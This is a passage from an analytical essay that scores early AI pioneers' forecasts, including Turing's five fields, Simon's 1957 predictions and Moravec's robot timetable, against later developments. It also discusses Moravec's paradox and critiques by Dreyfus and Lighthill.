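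The abilities also arrived in a different order. Moravec expected robots to master perception and movement first, and then acquire reasoning in the fourth generation. His example of third-generation thinking was a robot explaining that it had put candles on the table because its owner liked candlelit dinners. A language model in 2026 can easily give that kind of explanation, but no robot can reliably lay a table.

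### Whether intelligence followed the hardware

Robots' abilities did not quickly catch up with computing power. Intel's fastest desktop processor of 2010 cost $999 and ran at about 147,600 MIPS, more than Moravec's figure for a mouse, but it took another fifteen years for a robot to do the work he expected at the lizard level. In 1999 Moravec said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill after computers had become powerful enough to match the whole brain. Robots have had access to that much power for only a few years and are still improving, so it is too early to conclude that brains can do something computers cannot.

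McCarthy had questioned the argument within weeks of the 1976 essay. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that the ideas of the day would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power. As a test, he proposed that Moravec leave a computer running overnight and show that it had understood a photograph, which should be possible if speed was the only obstacle. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 should be able to do everything the visual system does to one image in 160,000 seconds, and the newer KL-10 in 32,000, or about nine hours.

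Nobody could do that in 1976, which shows that researchers lacked a suitable program as well as speed. But finding the program took far more computing than running it. AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, does about 1.4 billion operations to classify a picture. A computer doing a million operations a second could do that in less than half an hour, if it had enough memory. Training the network took about 4.7 × 10^17 operations, which would take the same computer about 15,000 years. McCarthy was right that a slow machine could in principle recognise objects, but no laboratory could have discovered how with the computers of 1976.

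Moravec had anticipated part of this in his essay. He compared AI to early aviation, where engineers learned more from flying clumsy aeroplanes than from designing perfect ones, and concluded that "with enough power anything will fly". He argued that more computing power would let researchers test competing methods instead of arguing about them. New Savanna (2026) quotes a computer vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing elegant specialised networks. In early 2021 a simple system with far more training outperformed them, and he then discovered that Moravec had made the case for computing power in 1976.

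Hanson objected in 1998 that faster machines might not help with the problems many AI researchers had chosen, which seemed limited by knowledge. He said these researchers had avoided the fields where progress had followed computer speed, such as chess and speech recognition, because those fields looked limited by speed. Moravec conceded that intelligence needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but still considered computing power the main constraint. He added that discoveries depend on luck, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets", so ten researchers with supercomputers could not replace a thousand with ordinary machines.

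Language models have largely overcome Hanson's objection for knowledge that people write down. They acquired it by training on vast amounts of text, which required enormous computing power. Robots have no comparable record of how things feel and move. Physical Intelligence trained its 2025 model on about 400 hours of data from mobile robots, plus data from other robots and the web. Hanson's distinction may therefore explain why human-equivalent hardware has advanced machine conversation more than robotic housework.

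Moravec's brain figure is surprisingly close to what it takes to run a language model. At 8 × 10^11 operations for each word or piece of a word, LLaMa-3.1-405B could in principle produce about 125 of them a second on a machine doing 100 trillion operations a second. Training the model was much more expensive. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which can be compared with thirty years of activity in Moravec's brain:

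3.8 × 10^25 / (10^14 a second × 9.5 × 10^8 seconds) = 400

Meta's training run used as much computing as 400 brains would in thirty years, by Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec had foreseen the division between training and use, writing in 1998 that factories might train robot programs on computers a thousand times as powerful as the robots' own and then copy the results into every robot. Meta used up to 16,000 processors, each about ten times as fast as his estimate for a brain, so the actual factor was closer to 160,000.

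Moravec also made a mistake about economics. He thought nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he expected human-level AI only once a computer as powerful as the brain cost $1,000. But a company that trains a model once can sell its work to millions of customers, which makes a very expensive computer worth buying. If human-level AI exists on the lenient reading, it arrived six years after the affordable hardware, as Moravec would have expected. However, cheap home computers had little to do with its arrival, because the training took place in data centres. The gap is 21 years if measured from the BlueGene/L supercomputer.

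Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon* described how researchers might find the missing ideas only after the necessary computing had become cheap and plentiful. In image recognition, ideas and hardware seem to have improved together. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. They estimated that ordinary improvement in computer chips would have cut the cost by a factor of 11 over the same period.

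## Which abilities they expected to be hard or easy

Moravec based his timetable for robots on his view that seeing and moving are harder for machines than reasoning. Turing in 1948 and Simon in 1960 had already expected machines to have the most trouble with work that depends on the senses and the body, though writers often treat this idea as a discovery of the 1980s that overturned what the founders of AI believed. Simon was much more accurate about this than about his dates.

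### Turing's five fields

Turing gave his view in a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A 1969 edition dated the report to September 1947, but Copeland, in *Intelligent Machinery*, dates it to the summer of 1948 because Turing mentions how the Manchester computer was working on July 8 of that year.

Turing first considered replacing every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones and wheels. To learn for itself, this robot would have to roam the countryside, where he thought it would be a serious danger to the ordinary citizen. He called this probably the "sure" way to make a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable. He proposed instead to build a brain with almost no body, and named five fields in which it could practise:

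- games such as chess, noughts and crosses, bridge and poker
- learning languages
- translating languages
- cryptography
- mathematics

Turing compared the fields by how much contact with the outside world they required. Games and cryptography needed little. A chess machine, for example, only has to tell apart the positions on a specially made board and announce its moves. Translation and mathematics had the same advantage "to a lesser extent", and he wanted to avoid branches of mathematics that rely on diagrams. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive, but it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

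Turing expected cryptography to be the most rewarding field because a codebreaker's problem resembles a physicist's. The intercepted messages correspond to the evidence, the cipher system to the laws of nature, and the day's key to a physical constant. A digital machine can work much more easily on the codebreaker's problem than on the physicist's.

Turing's remarks imply that games and cryptography would be easiest for machines, translation and mathematics harder, and language learning hardest. He did not predict the order in which machines would master these fields, so a grader should treat any score for that order as approximate.

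Turing's reason for putting language last was wrong. Language models learned to converse from text, without moving around and at first without seeing anything. But they needed far more language than a person does. A child hears about 100 million words by age 13, and Meta trained LLaMa-3.1-405B on more than 100,000 times as many. Turing may still have been right that people need bodies to learn a language so quickly.

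### Simon's list and the appeal of chess

Simon's ordering comes from his 1960 argument about comparative advantage. In the passage Muehlhauser quotes, Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs that require "flexible manipulation" of the rougher parts of the environment. He named some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some problem solving without a set procedure, and services that depend on face-to-face contact. He also expected people to spend more of their time maintaining the systems that did the work.

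Simon's judgement of physical work was good, although comparative advantage is an imperfect guide to difficulty. Driverless trucks have hauled ore in some mines since 2008, but in 2026 people still operated most excavators and did nearly all plumbing. He was less accurate about unstructured problems. Language models now write software and prove new theorems, though people still choose most of the problems. Face-to-face service has mostly stayed with people, but this is weak evidence that it is hard to automate, because many customers prefer a person.

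Simon therefore had roughly Moravec's ordering of hard and easy abilities 28 years before *Mind Children*. His larger mistake was to treat chess and theorem proving as samples of thinking in general. Feigenbaum and McCorduck pointed out in 1983 that the early researchers could have noticed how many brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional, and how many brilliant people play mediocre chess. If people can be skilled at chess without high general intelligence, or the reverse, a program can too.

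Some of the founders underestimated perception. Wiener wrote that engineers had effectively solved the problem of artificial sense organs, and Minsky's laboratory treated getting a computer to name everyday objects as work for one summer.

Shannon saw the difficulty earlier than most. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that the mathematician Edward Moore had placed him "a little left of center", slightly towards the believers, on a chart of how far computer scientists thought machines resembled brains. Shannon said that computers were good at long sequences of calculations but that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were "unusually difficult and cumbersome" for them. He suspected that such tasks might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components shared each function and no single component had a job that was easy to describe. He thought such a machine might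 be very hard to invent.

Shannon was right about pattern recognition, and his description of shared functions fits neural networks well. But engineers run those networks on digital chips, so they did not need an entirely new type of computer. In 1963 he also said that first-rate translation would require a computer to have "some primitive notion, at least, of the meaning" of the text, and called this a formidable step.

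In 1962, I. J. Good noted that evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby, and that only about a million of those years were spent in human form. He suggested that the main problem might be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine like a baby would cost many times more than the lizard, but a "baby Newton" would cost only slightly more than an ordinary baby. This is close to Moravec's later argument, yet Good expected the whole process to be complete by 1978, which was far too early.

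### When each ability reached expert level

An ability can reach expert level on a narrow test decades before it does so on a broad one.

| Ability | Narrow criterion | Year | Broad criterion | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebreaking | Searches for a cipher's daily settings faster than people can | 1940 | Helps to find new weaknesses in ciphers now in use | 2026 |
| Mathematics | Settles a question that had defeated mathematicians | 1996 | Finds and proves an important new theorem | 2026 |
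| Games | Beats the world chess champion in a match | 1997 | Beats leading professionals at six-player poker | 2019 |
| Image recognition | Sorts photographs by the objects in them with fewer errors than a trained person | 2015 | Reads everyday scenes as dependably as people do | None |
| Translation | Matches professionals on single sentences of news | 2018 | Translates contracts and treaties without an expert's check | None |
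| Driving | Has fewer injury crashes than people in mapped cities | About 2023 | Drives wherever a licensed person can | None |
| Open conversation | Passes as human for five minutes | 2025 | Passes as human with no limit on time or subject | 2026 |
| Household manipulation | Does everyday chores in an unfamiliar home as well as a person | None | Does the full range of housework and repairs | None |

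The first codebreaking date is earlier than Turing's report. During the war he had helped to design the bombes, the secret machines that searched for the settings of the German Enigma cipher, so he knew that machines could do part of this work. The later date comes from *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026), which reported that, while testing unreleased models, each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies are withholding their methods, so the public doesn't know how much of the work the models did alone.

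The translation date also depends on the test. In March 2018 Microsoft reported that bilingual judges, who saw sentences one at a time, rated its Chinese-to-English news translations as highly as professional ones. Other researchers soon found that judges preferred the human translations when they could read whole documents.

Driving is the clearest case of a physical skill at which machines outperform people under some conditions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published its first comparisons with human drivers over millions of driverless miles in 2023. In a much larger analysis, covering more than 270 million miles through June 2026, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026).

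However, on November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A learner driver would probably have understood why the patrol cars were there. The crash figures mainly measure how well the cars avoid crashes, which is a different ability from making sense of an unusual scene.

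### Scoring Turing's ordering

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and a value near 0 means that neither is much use for predicting the other. For the most common version, Spearman's, a grader numbers the items in each ordering and gives tied items the average of the places they share. The grader then subtracts the average rank, which is 3 for five items. If x and y are the results for the two orderings:

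rank correlation = sum of (x × y) / √(sum of x² × sum of y²)

Using the narrow criteria, with open conversation standing in for language learning, Turing's five fields give these figures:

| Field | Turing's rank | Rank by arrival | x | y | x × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1.5 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cryptography | 1.5 | 1 | −1.5 | −2 | 3 |
| Translation | 3.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
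| Learning languages | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The products add up to 7, the squares of x to 9 and the squares of y to 10:

7 / √(9 × 10) = 0.74

That looks like strong agreement, but five items are very few. There are 120 possible orders of arrival, and 12 of them would score at least as well, so chance alone would do this well one time in ten. The result also depends heavily on the dates:

| Dates used | Order of arrival | Rank correlation |
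|---|---|---|
| All narrow | Cryptography, mathematics, games, translation, languages | 0.74 |
| Narrow, but broad for cryptography | Mathematics, games, translation, languages, cryptography | −0.05 |
| All broad | Games, languages, mathematics, cryptography, translation | 0.05 |
| All broad, with language learned from as few words as a child hears | Games, mathematics, cryptography, then translation and languages, both still open | 0.68 |

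Changing the date for cryptography alone removes the agreement. Arguably, a machine built before 1948 should not count towards a forecast made in 1948. Leaving cryptography out gives 0.63, but that figure means even less with only four fields. The last row fits Turing's wording best, because he wrote of "learning" languages and compared training machines with educating children. His ordering was probably better than chance, though the evidence is too weak to say by how much.

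### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, were easier for computers than perception and movement, which people find effortless. In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old (quoted in Arvind Narayanan, *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, 2026).

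He was not the first to say so. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, had already called it a "myth" that reasoning was fairly easy to automate and recognition very difficult. Minsky, however, had come to agree with the idea. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he titled one section "Easy Things Are Hard" and described the years he and Papert had spent getting a mechanical hand, a television camera and a computer to build with children's blocks. He concluded that we are "least aware of what our minds do best".

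Moravec learned the same lesson from robots. In 1991 he recalled that the reasoning programs of the early 1970s did about as well as college freshmen, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks and often failed completely. By then Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would still have been complicated and unreliable.

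He also estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas of reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. His example for arithmetic was calculating π. William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits by hand, finishing in 1873, and every digit after the 527th was wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits in a few months.

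Later, in 1997, Moravec described the ordering as a landscape, with computers as a flood rising from the bottom. Arithmetic and memorisation are in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the high peaks. *AI: The Great Flood*, a page on the LifeArchitect website, quotes the passage.

The order in which machines gained these abilities matches Moravec's landscape at both ends. Arithmetic came first, chess was early, and in 2026 robots still could not do housework dependably. The middle fits less well, because machines could name objects in photographs by 2015 and drive in cities by about 2023 but did not discover an important theorem until 2026. The theorem provers Moravec knew searched for proofs of statements people gave them, which is much easier than finding a statement worth proving. Machines could also hold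 a conversation before they could do dependable work with their hands, although Moravec put both social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the high peaks.

### Why some abilities came first

Moravec used evolution to explain the paradox. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made the brain very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. A computer therefore needs much less power to match human reasoning than human sight. People misjudge the difficulty because almost everyone can see and walk, while few can play chess well.

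The age of a skill helps explain why a common skill can be hard to build, but it is not enough to predict the difficulty. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds that doing the task better must also have greatly improved an animal's chances of leaving descendants. Better communication helped little if other animals could not understand it. That may be true, but this second condition makes the theory harder to test, because anyone can explain an exception by supposing that selection was weak.

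Erdil also argues that the size of the genome limits what evolution could have supplied. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can hold at most 750 megabytes (Erdil's own figure is 400 megabytes). The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the strength of every connection. Evolution could supply a good design and good methods of learning, but each person has to learn most of the details.

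If people learn most of what they know, the supply of training data should matter for machines too. Erdil expects early automation where evolutionary selection was weak and machines can train on much more data than a person sees in a lifetime. Driving and housework both require perception and movement, so evolution alone gives little reason to expect driving to be automated first. The difference in data does give a reason, because cars can record millions of miles of driving, while robots have had far less data about kitchens. Driving also requires the computer only to steer and change speed, whereas a hand has many more ways to move.

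Narayanan suggests that the ease of checking a machine's answers is another cause. A chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won each one, but nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately. He thinks success in closed fields with fixed rules misled researchers, and he wrote in January 2026 that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in law or science was "very much unsolved". The theorems Claude found later that year weaken his claim about science, but they fit his explanation, because software can check a mathematical proof line by line.

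In December 2024 Erdil predicted that machines would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, writing, composing and parts of management before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later he was right about mathematics and programming, and there was no sign that robots would soon replace plumbers. This counts against Narayanan's claim that Moravec's paradox has no predictive power. But it does not show that evolution is the cause, because mathematics and programming also have plentiful data and answers that are easy to check.

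### Whether the examples are typical

The examples people choose may also make the paradox look more general than it is. Narayanan notes that thousands of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. Others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. AI researchers seldom discuss either kind, because the easy tasks are dull and they make little progress on the hard ones.

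An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks of each kind: easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people and easy only for machines. A task's difficulty for people then tells you nothing about its difficulty for machines, and the correlation is 0. If researchers discuss all 200 tasks on which people and machines differ but only 10 of each kind on which they agree, the correlation among the tasks they discuss is:

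(10 × 10 − 100 × 100) / (110 × 110) = −0.82

The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* makes the same argument, naming protein folding and geopolitical forecasting among the tasks that are hard for both people and machines. Both examples are now out of date. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments could measure them. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, October 2026) reported that AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. Some tasks in the "hard for both" group therefore only needed better methods, and they became easier for machines while staying hard for people, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

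Narayanan complained that nobody had ever tested the paradox. The nearest thing to a test came ten months later, when Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 AI models 544 questions that most people can answer, in groups of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%).

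Kelly and colleagues also compared the models with people across 19 types of question and found a rank correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for people.

The way the researchers chose the questions probably exaggerates this result. Each question had to look easy for people, and at least one AI model in a panel had to fail it, so the researchers excluded tasks that people and machines both find easy or both find hard. The −0.64 describes the tasks on which people and machines were likely to differ, and the figure for all tasks could be much closer to zero.

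Other tests suggest that the weakness in vision is real. *HumanSightBench* (2026) set out to establish, independently of how models performed, that people could solve its 2,876 visual questions. It still found consistent weaknesses in the models. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on intuitive visual tasks by cause and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the picture did not show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. But all its tasks were visual, so a large share of perceptual errors is not surprising.

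Extra thinking time also helped much less with vision. Kelly and colleagues scored models by how often they answered all four variants of a question correctly on all four attempts. With more reasoning effort, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This fits Moravec's view that conscious reasoning cannot easily replace the older machinery of sight. Ease of checking explains this gap poorly, because anyone can check a count of mugs. The training data may be part of the problem, since captions seldom state how many objects are in a picture or exactly where they are.

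The difference is shrinking quickly. On the same demanding measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.8% on mathematical and rule-following questions and 30.5% on vision, while its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 83.3% and 62.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 98.3% and 90.2%. On a single try, the best five models answered 96–98% of all the questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for individual people on the original version of each question. Object recognition stopped being a good example of Moravec's paradox after neural networks improved sharply in about 2012. If later models perform like the newest ones, simple questions about pictures will soon stop being a good example too, and the best ones left will be physical tasks such as clearing a table or repairing a pipe.

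## The combined score, set beside sceptics and surveys of the time

On the strict readings, all 13 predictions in the founders' main score were too early, typically by a factor of at least 2.2. On the lenient readings, the typical factor falls to about 1.8. Several contemporaries gave equally poor dates, but a 1972 poll of computer scientists came much closer.

### The combined table

Log errors are measured in doublings, and a plus sign marks a minimum for a prediction that is still open. Wiener's prediction and the *Life* quotation attributed to Minsky each named a range of years. For these, an event inside the range scores 0, and the error for a later event is measured from the end of the range. For Minsky's "within a generation" and Simon's psychology prediction, whose date is uncertain, the log error is the midpoint of the two possible values.

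| Predictor and year | Claim | Years predicted | Years taken (strict) | Log error (strict) | Log error (lenient) | Confidence in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | Five-minute test | 50 | 75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | High |
| Turing, 1950 | Machines accepted as thinking | 50 | 76+ | 0.60+ | 0.60+ | High |
| Turing, 1952 | Test with no questions barred | At least 100 | 74+ | Not yet due | −0.43 or lower | Fairly high: script only |
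| Wiener, 1950 | Automatic control comes into its own | 10–20 | 76+ | 1.93+ | 0 | High |
| Simon, 1957 | Chess champion | 10 | 49 | 2.29 | 2.00 | High |
| Simon, 1957 | Important new theorem | 10 | 69 | 2.79 | 1.96 | High |
| Simon, 1957 | Music critics value | 10 | 69+ | 2.79+ | 2.00 | High |
| Simon, 1957 | Psychology as programs | 10 | 69+ | 2.79+ | 1.46 | High |
| Simon, 1960 | Any work a man can do | 20 | 66+ | 1.72+ | 1.72 | High |
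| Minsky, 1967 | AI substantially solved | 20–35 | 59+ | 1.16+ | 1.16 | High |
| McCarthy, 1968 | Program defeats Levy | 10 | 21 | 1.07 | 0 | High |
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots do simple chores | 19 | 35+ | 0.88+ | 0.84 | High |
| Moravec, 1991 | Robots adapt to their jobs | 29 | 35+ | 0.27+ | 0.23 | High |
| Moravec, about 2000 | Vacuum cleaner that maps, recharges and empties itself | 10 | 18 | 0.85 | 0.85 | High |
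| McCarthy, 1963 | Fully intelligent machine | 10 | 63+ | 2.66+ | 2.66 | Low: second-hand |
| Minsky, 1970 | Average human intelligence | 3–8 | 56+ | 2.81+ | 2.81+ | Low: disputed |

The last two rows do not count towards the main score because their sources are doubtful. The table omits hedged statements, McCarthy's "five to 500 years", Wiener's economic forecast and the two generations of robots that Moravec expected after 2026. It also omits Moravec's forecasts of computer prices because they do not predict an ability.

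The median of the 13 strict errors is Minsky's 1.16, which gives the factor of 2.2. That factor would be 2.1 if he meant a generation of 35 years and 2.95 if he meant 20. Eight of the 13 predictions are still open, so the median can only stay the same or rise. On the lenient readings, 11 of 14 predictions were too early, two were on time, and Turing's 1952 prediction was too late.

| Predictions included | Strict: median ratio | Strict: too early | Lenient: median ratio | Lenient: too early |
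|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score | 2.2+ | 13 of 13 | 1.8+ | 11 of 14 |
| With the two doubtful sources | 3.3+ | 15 of 15 | 2.0+ | 13 of 16 |
| Without Simon's four from 1957 | 1.8+ | 9 of 9 | 1.4+ | 7 of 10 |
| With Moravec's computer prices | 2.1+ | 14 of 16 | 1.5+ | 12 of 19 |
| One average for each person | 2.2+ | 6 of 6 | About 1.3 | 4 of 6 |

The direction of the error is much more certain than its size. Leaving out the vacuum cleaner prediction, for example, raises the strict median from 2.2 to 2.7, so the median should not be quoted to one decimal place without a warning.

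The 13 predictions are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they were not independent. If each were a separate coin toss, all 13 would be too early by chance once in 8,192 tries. But Simon made four of them in a single speech, and the founders read one another's work. Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, thought that Newell, Shaw and Simon's description of their chess program as "good in the opening" had encouraged Wiener to overrate chess machines in 1959. If each person counts once, the odds are one in 64. Strict criteria also make predictions more likely to look too early, since a more demanding test can only move the date of an event later.

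### Dates from other people

Other people's forecasts show whether the founders were unusually bad at predicting AI. Dreyfus collected several short ones in his 1965 paper, and Muehlhauser quotes most of the others discussed below.

| Predictor and year | Claim | Years predicted | Years taken | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reifler, 1957 | Device that reads a whole page at a glance | 2 | 19 | 9.5 |
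| Bar-Hillel, 1959 | Versatile print reader | 5 | 17 | 3.4 |
| Good, 1959 | Really useful artificial brain | 20 | 67+ | 3.4+ |
| Gelernter, 1960 | Machines prove interesting theorems in number theory | 3 | At most 66 | At most 22 |
| Licklider, 1960 | Close partnership between people and computers | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Good, 1962 | Explosion of machine intelligence | 16 | 64+ | 4+ |
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 35 | 61+ | 1.7+ |
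| Good, 1970 | Ultraintelligent machine | 24 | 56+ | 2.3+ |

The two print-reader forecasts are graded against the Kurzweil Reading Machine of 1976, which read ordinary print aloud in many typefaces. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and a leading critic of machine translation, had cited Erwin Reifler's forecast as an example of excessive optimism. Bar-Hillel's own forecast of five years, which he said reflected the best estimates he knew of, was also far too short. Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program at IBM, thought hardly any expert would dispute his forecast of three years. The clearest example of the kind of theorem Gelernter predicted is the one Claude found in 2026, though an earlier program may have met his vague standard.

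Good's four dates have an average log error of at least 1.44, a factor of 2.7, so he did slightly worse than the founders. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one before the end of the century. Between 1959 and 1970 his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, about 1.4 years per year, so by his estimate the machine went from 20 years away to 24.

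J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later funded much of American computer science, was more careful. In his 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", he reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He allowed "say, five years" to develop a partnership in which people set the goals and judged the results while computers did the routine work. He allowed another 15 years to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500".

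The partnership between people and computers that Licklider predicted took eight years to arrive, if Douglas Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the mouse, on-screen editing and linked documents counts. Licklider's longest estimate of how long it would stay useful is 50 times his shortest, so he deserves little credit for being right about that. His description of how people and computers would divide the work has held up better. People still choose most of the goals in 2026, although computers now do much more than the routine part.

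### Grading the sceptics

Graders should score negative predictions the same way as positive ones. A prediction that a machine will not do something for 50 years fails if a machine does it in year 30, and the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is then at most 0.6. But "never" predicts an infinite wait, so one success makes the log error infinite. No number of failures can prove the prediction right, so a grader can only mark it as wrong or not yet refuted.

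Many sceptics avoided both kinds of claim, which was sensible but leaves little to score. Bellman attacked Simon's predictions without offering dates of his own, and Shannon thought machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future". At the 1961 panel where Minsky made his bets, McCarthy called Pierce's general picture of computers "almost completely false". Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted", but he declined to make a forecast.

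Mortimer Taube, a librarian, was bolder in a 1961 book. He argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system containing basic arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove. Muehlhauser answers that brains are intelligent without violating the theorem, so Taube needed to explain why machines could not be. Taube also argued that translation requires intuition, because words and phrases in different languages do not correspond one to one, and that computers cannot have intuition. He was right that a dictionary and rules would not be enough, but wrong that no machine could translate. Muehlhauser stopped reading after the first four chapters because he found them so unpersuasive.

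### Dreyfus and the limits of digital computers

Dreyfus's 1965 paper for RAND was a much better critique. He checked Simon's predictions two years before their deadline and found no sign that any would come true. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's program for discovering a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem, about the equal angles of an isosceles triangle, is elementary, and that Pappus had published the same proof in about AD 300.

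He saw the same pattern of early success at simple tasks followed by unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. He compared researchers who called each success a step towards intelligence to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon. This is the first-step fallacy, the assumption that solving a simplified problem is the first step on a continuous path to solving the full problem.

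Dreyfus argued that people use three abilities that programs lacked. They notice what matters without examining everything, distinguish essential features from accidental ones, and tolerate ambiguity. A chess player, for example, sees that a rook is undefended and only then starts to calculate. He used these abilities to divide intelligent activity into four areas:

- Rote association, such as looking up words in a mechanical dictionary. Computers could do this.
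- Simple formal tasks, such as checkers and reading typed pages. He expected further progress.
- Complex formal tasks, such as chess, Go and difficult proofs. He expected only limited success.
- Informal tasks, such as solving riddles, using ordinary language and recognising distorted patterns. He thought digital computers could not do these at all.

This was a good ordering of tasks by difficulty. Researchers had a mechanical dictionary by 1954 and a strong checkers program in the early 1960s, and computers beat champions at chess in 1997 and Go in 2016. Most of the progress on informal tasks came after 2012. But Dreyfus was wrong about the limit, since language models running on digital computers now answer riddles and handle ambiguous sentences.

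Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's whole critique impressive in hindsight, and on his more lenient reading it was largely right about the programs of the 1960s. But Dreyfus also wrote that progress on the hard areas must await "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only prototype, and he looked forward to "non-digital automata". These phrases describe a different kind of machine, so the strict reading is fairer for this part of his argument.

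Dreyfus was right about the chess programs of his day but wrong about what would improve them. He wrote that no program could play "even amateur chess", and reported that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. Two years after his paper, Greenblatt's program beat him. Dreyfus thought chess needed human judgement because the number of possible lines grows too quickly to search. But chess differed from checkers largely in degree, and Deep Blue overcame that difference by searching faster.

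One of his undated chess forecasts came true. He said that a player who picked the promising areas and left the calculation to a machine would be "a formidable opponent". In a 2005 online tournament, two amateurs with three computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Programs later became too strong for human advice to help.

In his reply to Dreyfus, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert accused him of treating his own inability to imagine an algorithm as evidence that none could exist. He also called Dreyfus's explanation of why machines could play checkers but not chess a "muddle". Papert was right about that error, but he defended the field's forecasts less convincingly, since he conceded that other people had made false claims about what AI had achieved.

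A careful reader in 1965 would have had trouble choosing between the optimists and the sceptics. Armstrong and colleagues point out that Dreyfus had no apparent background in AI, while the Dartmouth group included people who had built computers. They conclude that the Dartmouth predictions should have been more reliable by every reasonable test, but Dreyfus's turned out to be. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have joined the optimists if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

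### Lighthill's report and McCarthy's reply

In 1973 the sceptics gained influence over funding. Britain's Science Research Council had asked James Lighthill, an expert on fluid dynamics, to help it decide which AI research to support. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from four other scientists, including Michie. Lighthill approved of practical automation and of computer models of the nervous system. He thought work on robots was worthwhile only if it contributed to one of these.

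Lighthill's claims that McCarthy disputed were mostly judgements of past work, so they have no timing ratio. Lighthill was right that chess programs had reached only the level of an experienced amateur. But the record after 1973 is a poor test of his pessimism, because a forecast of slow progress is more likely to come true if it leads to funding cuts. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government used his report as the basis for ending AI support at all but two universities, and restored the funding in the 1980s.

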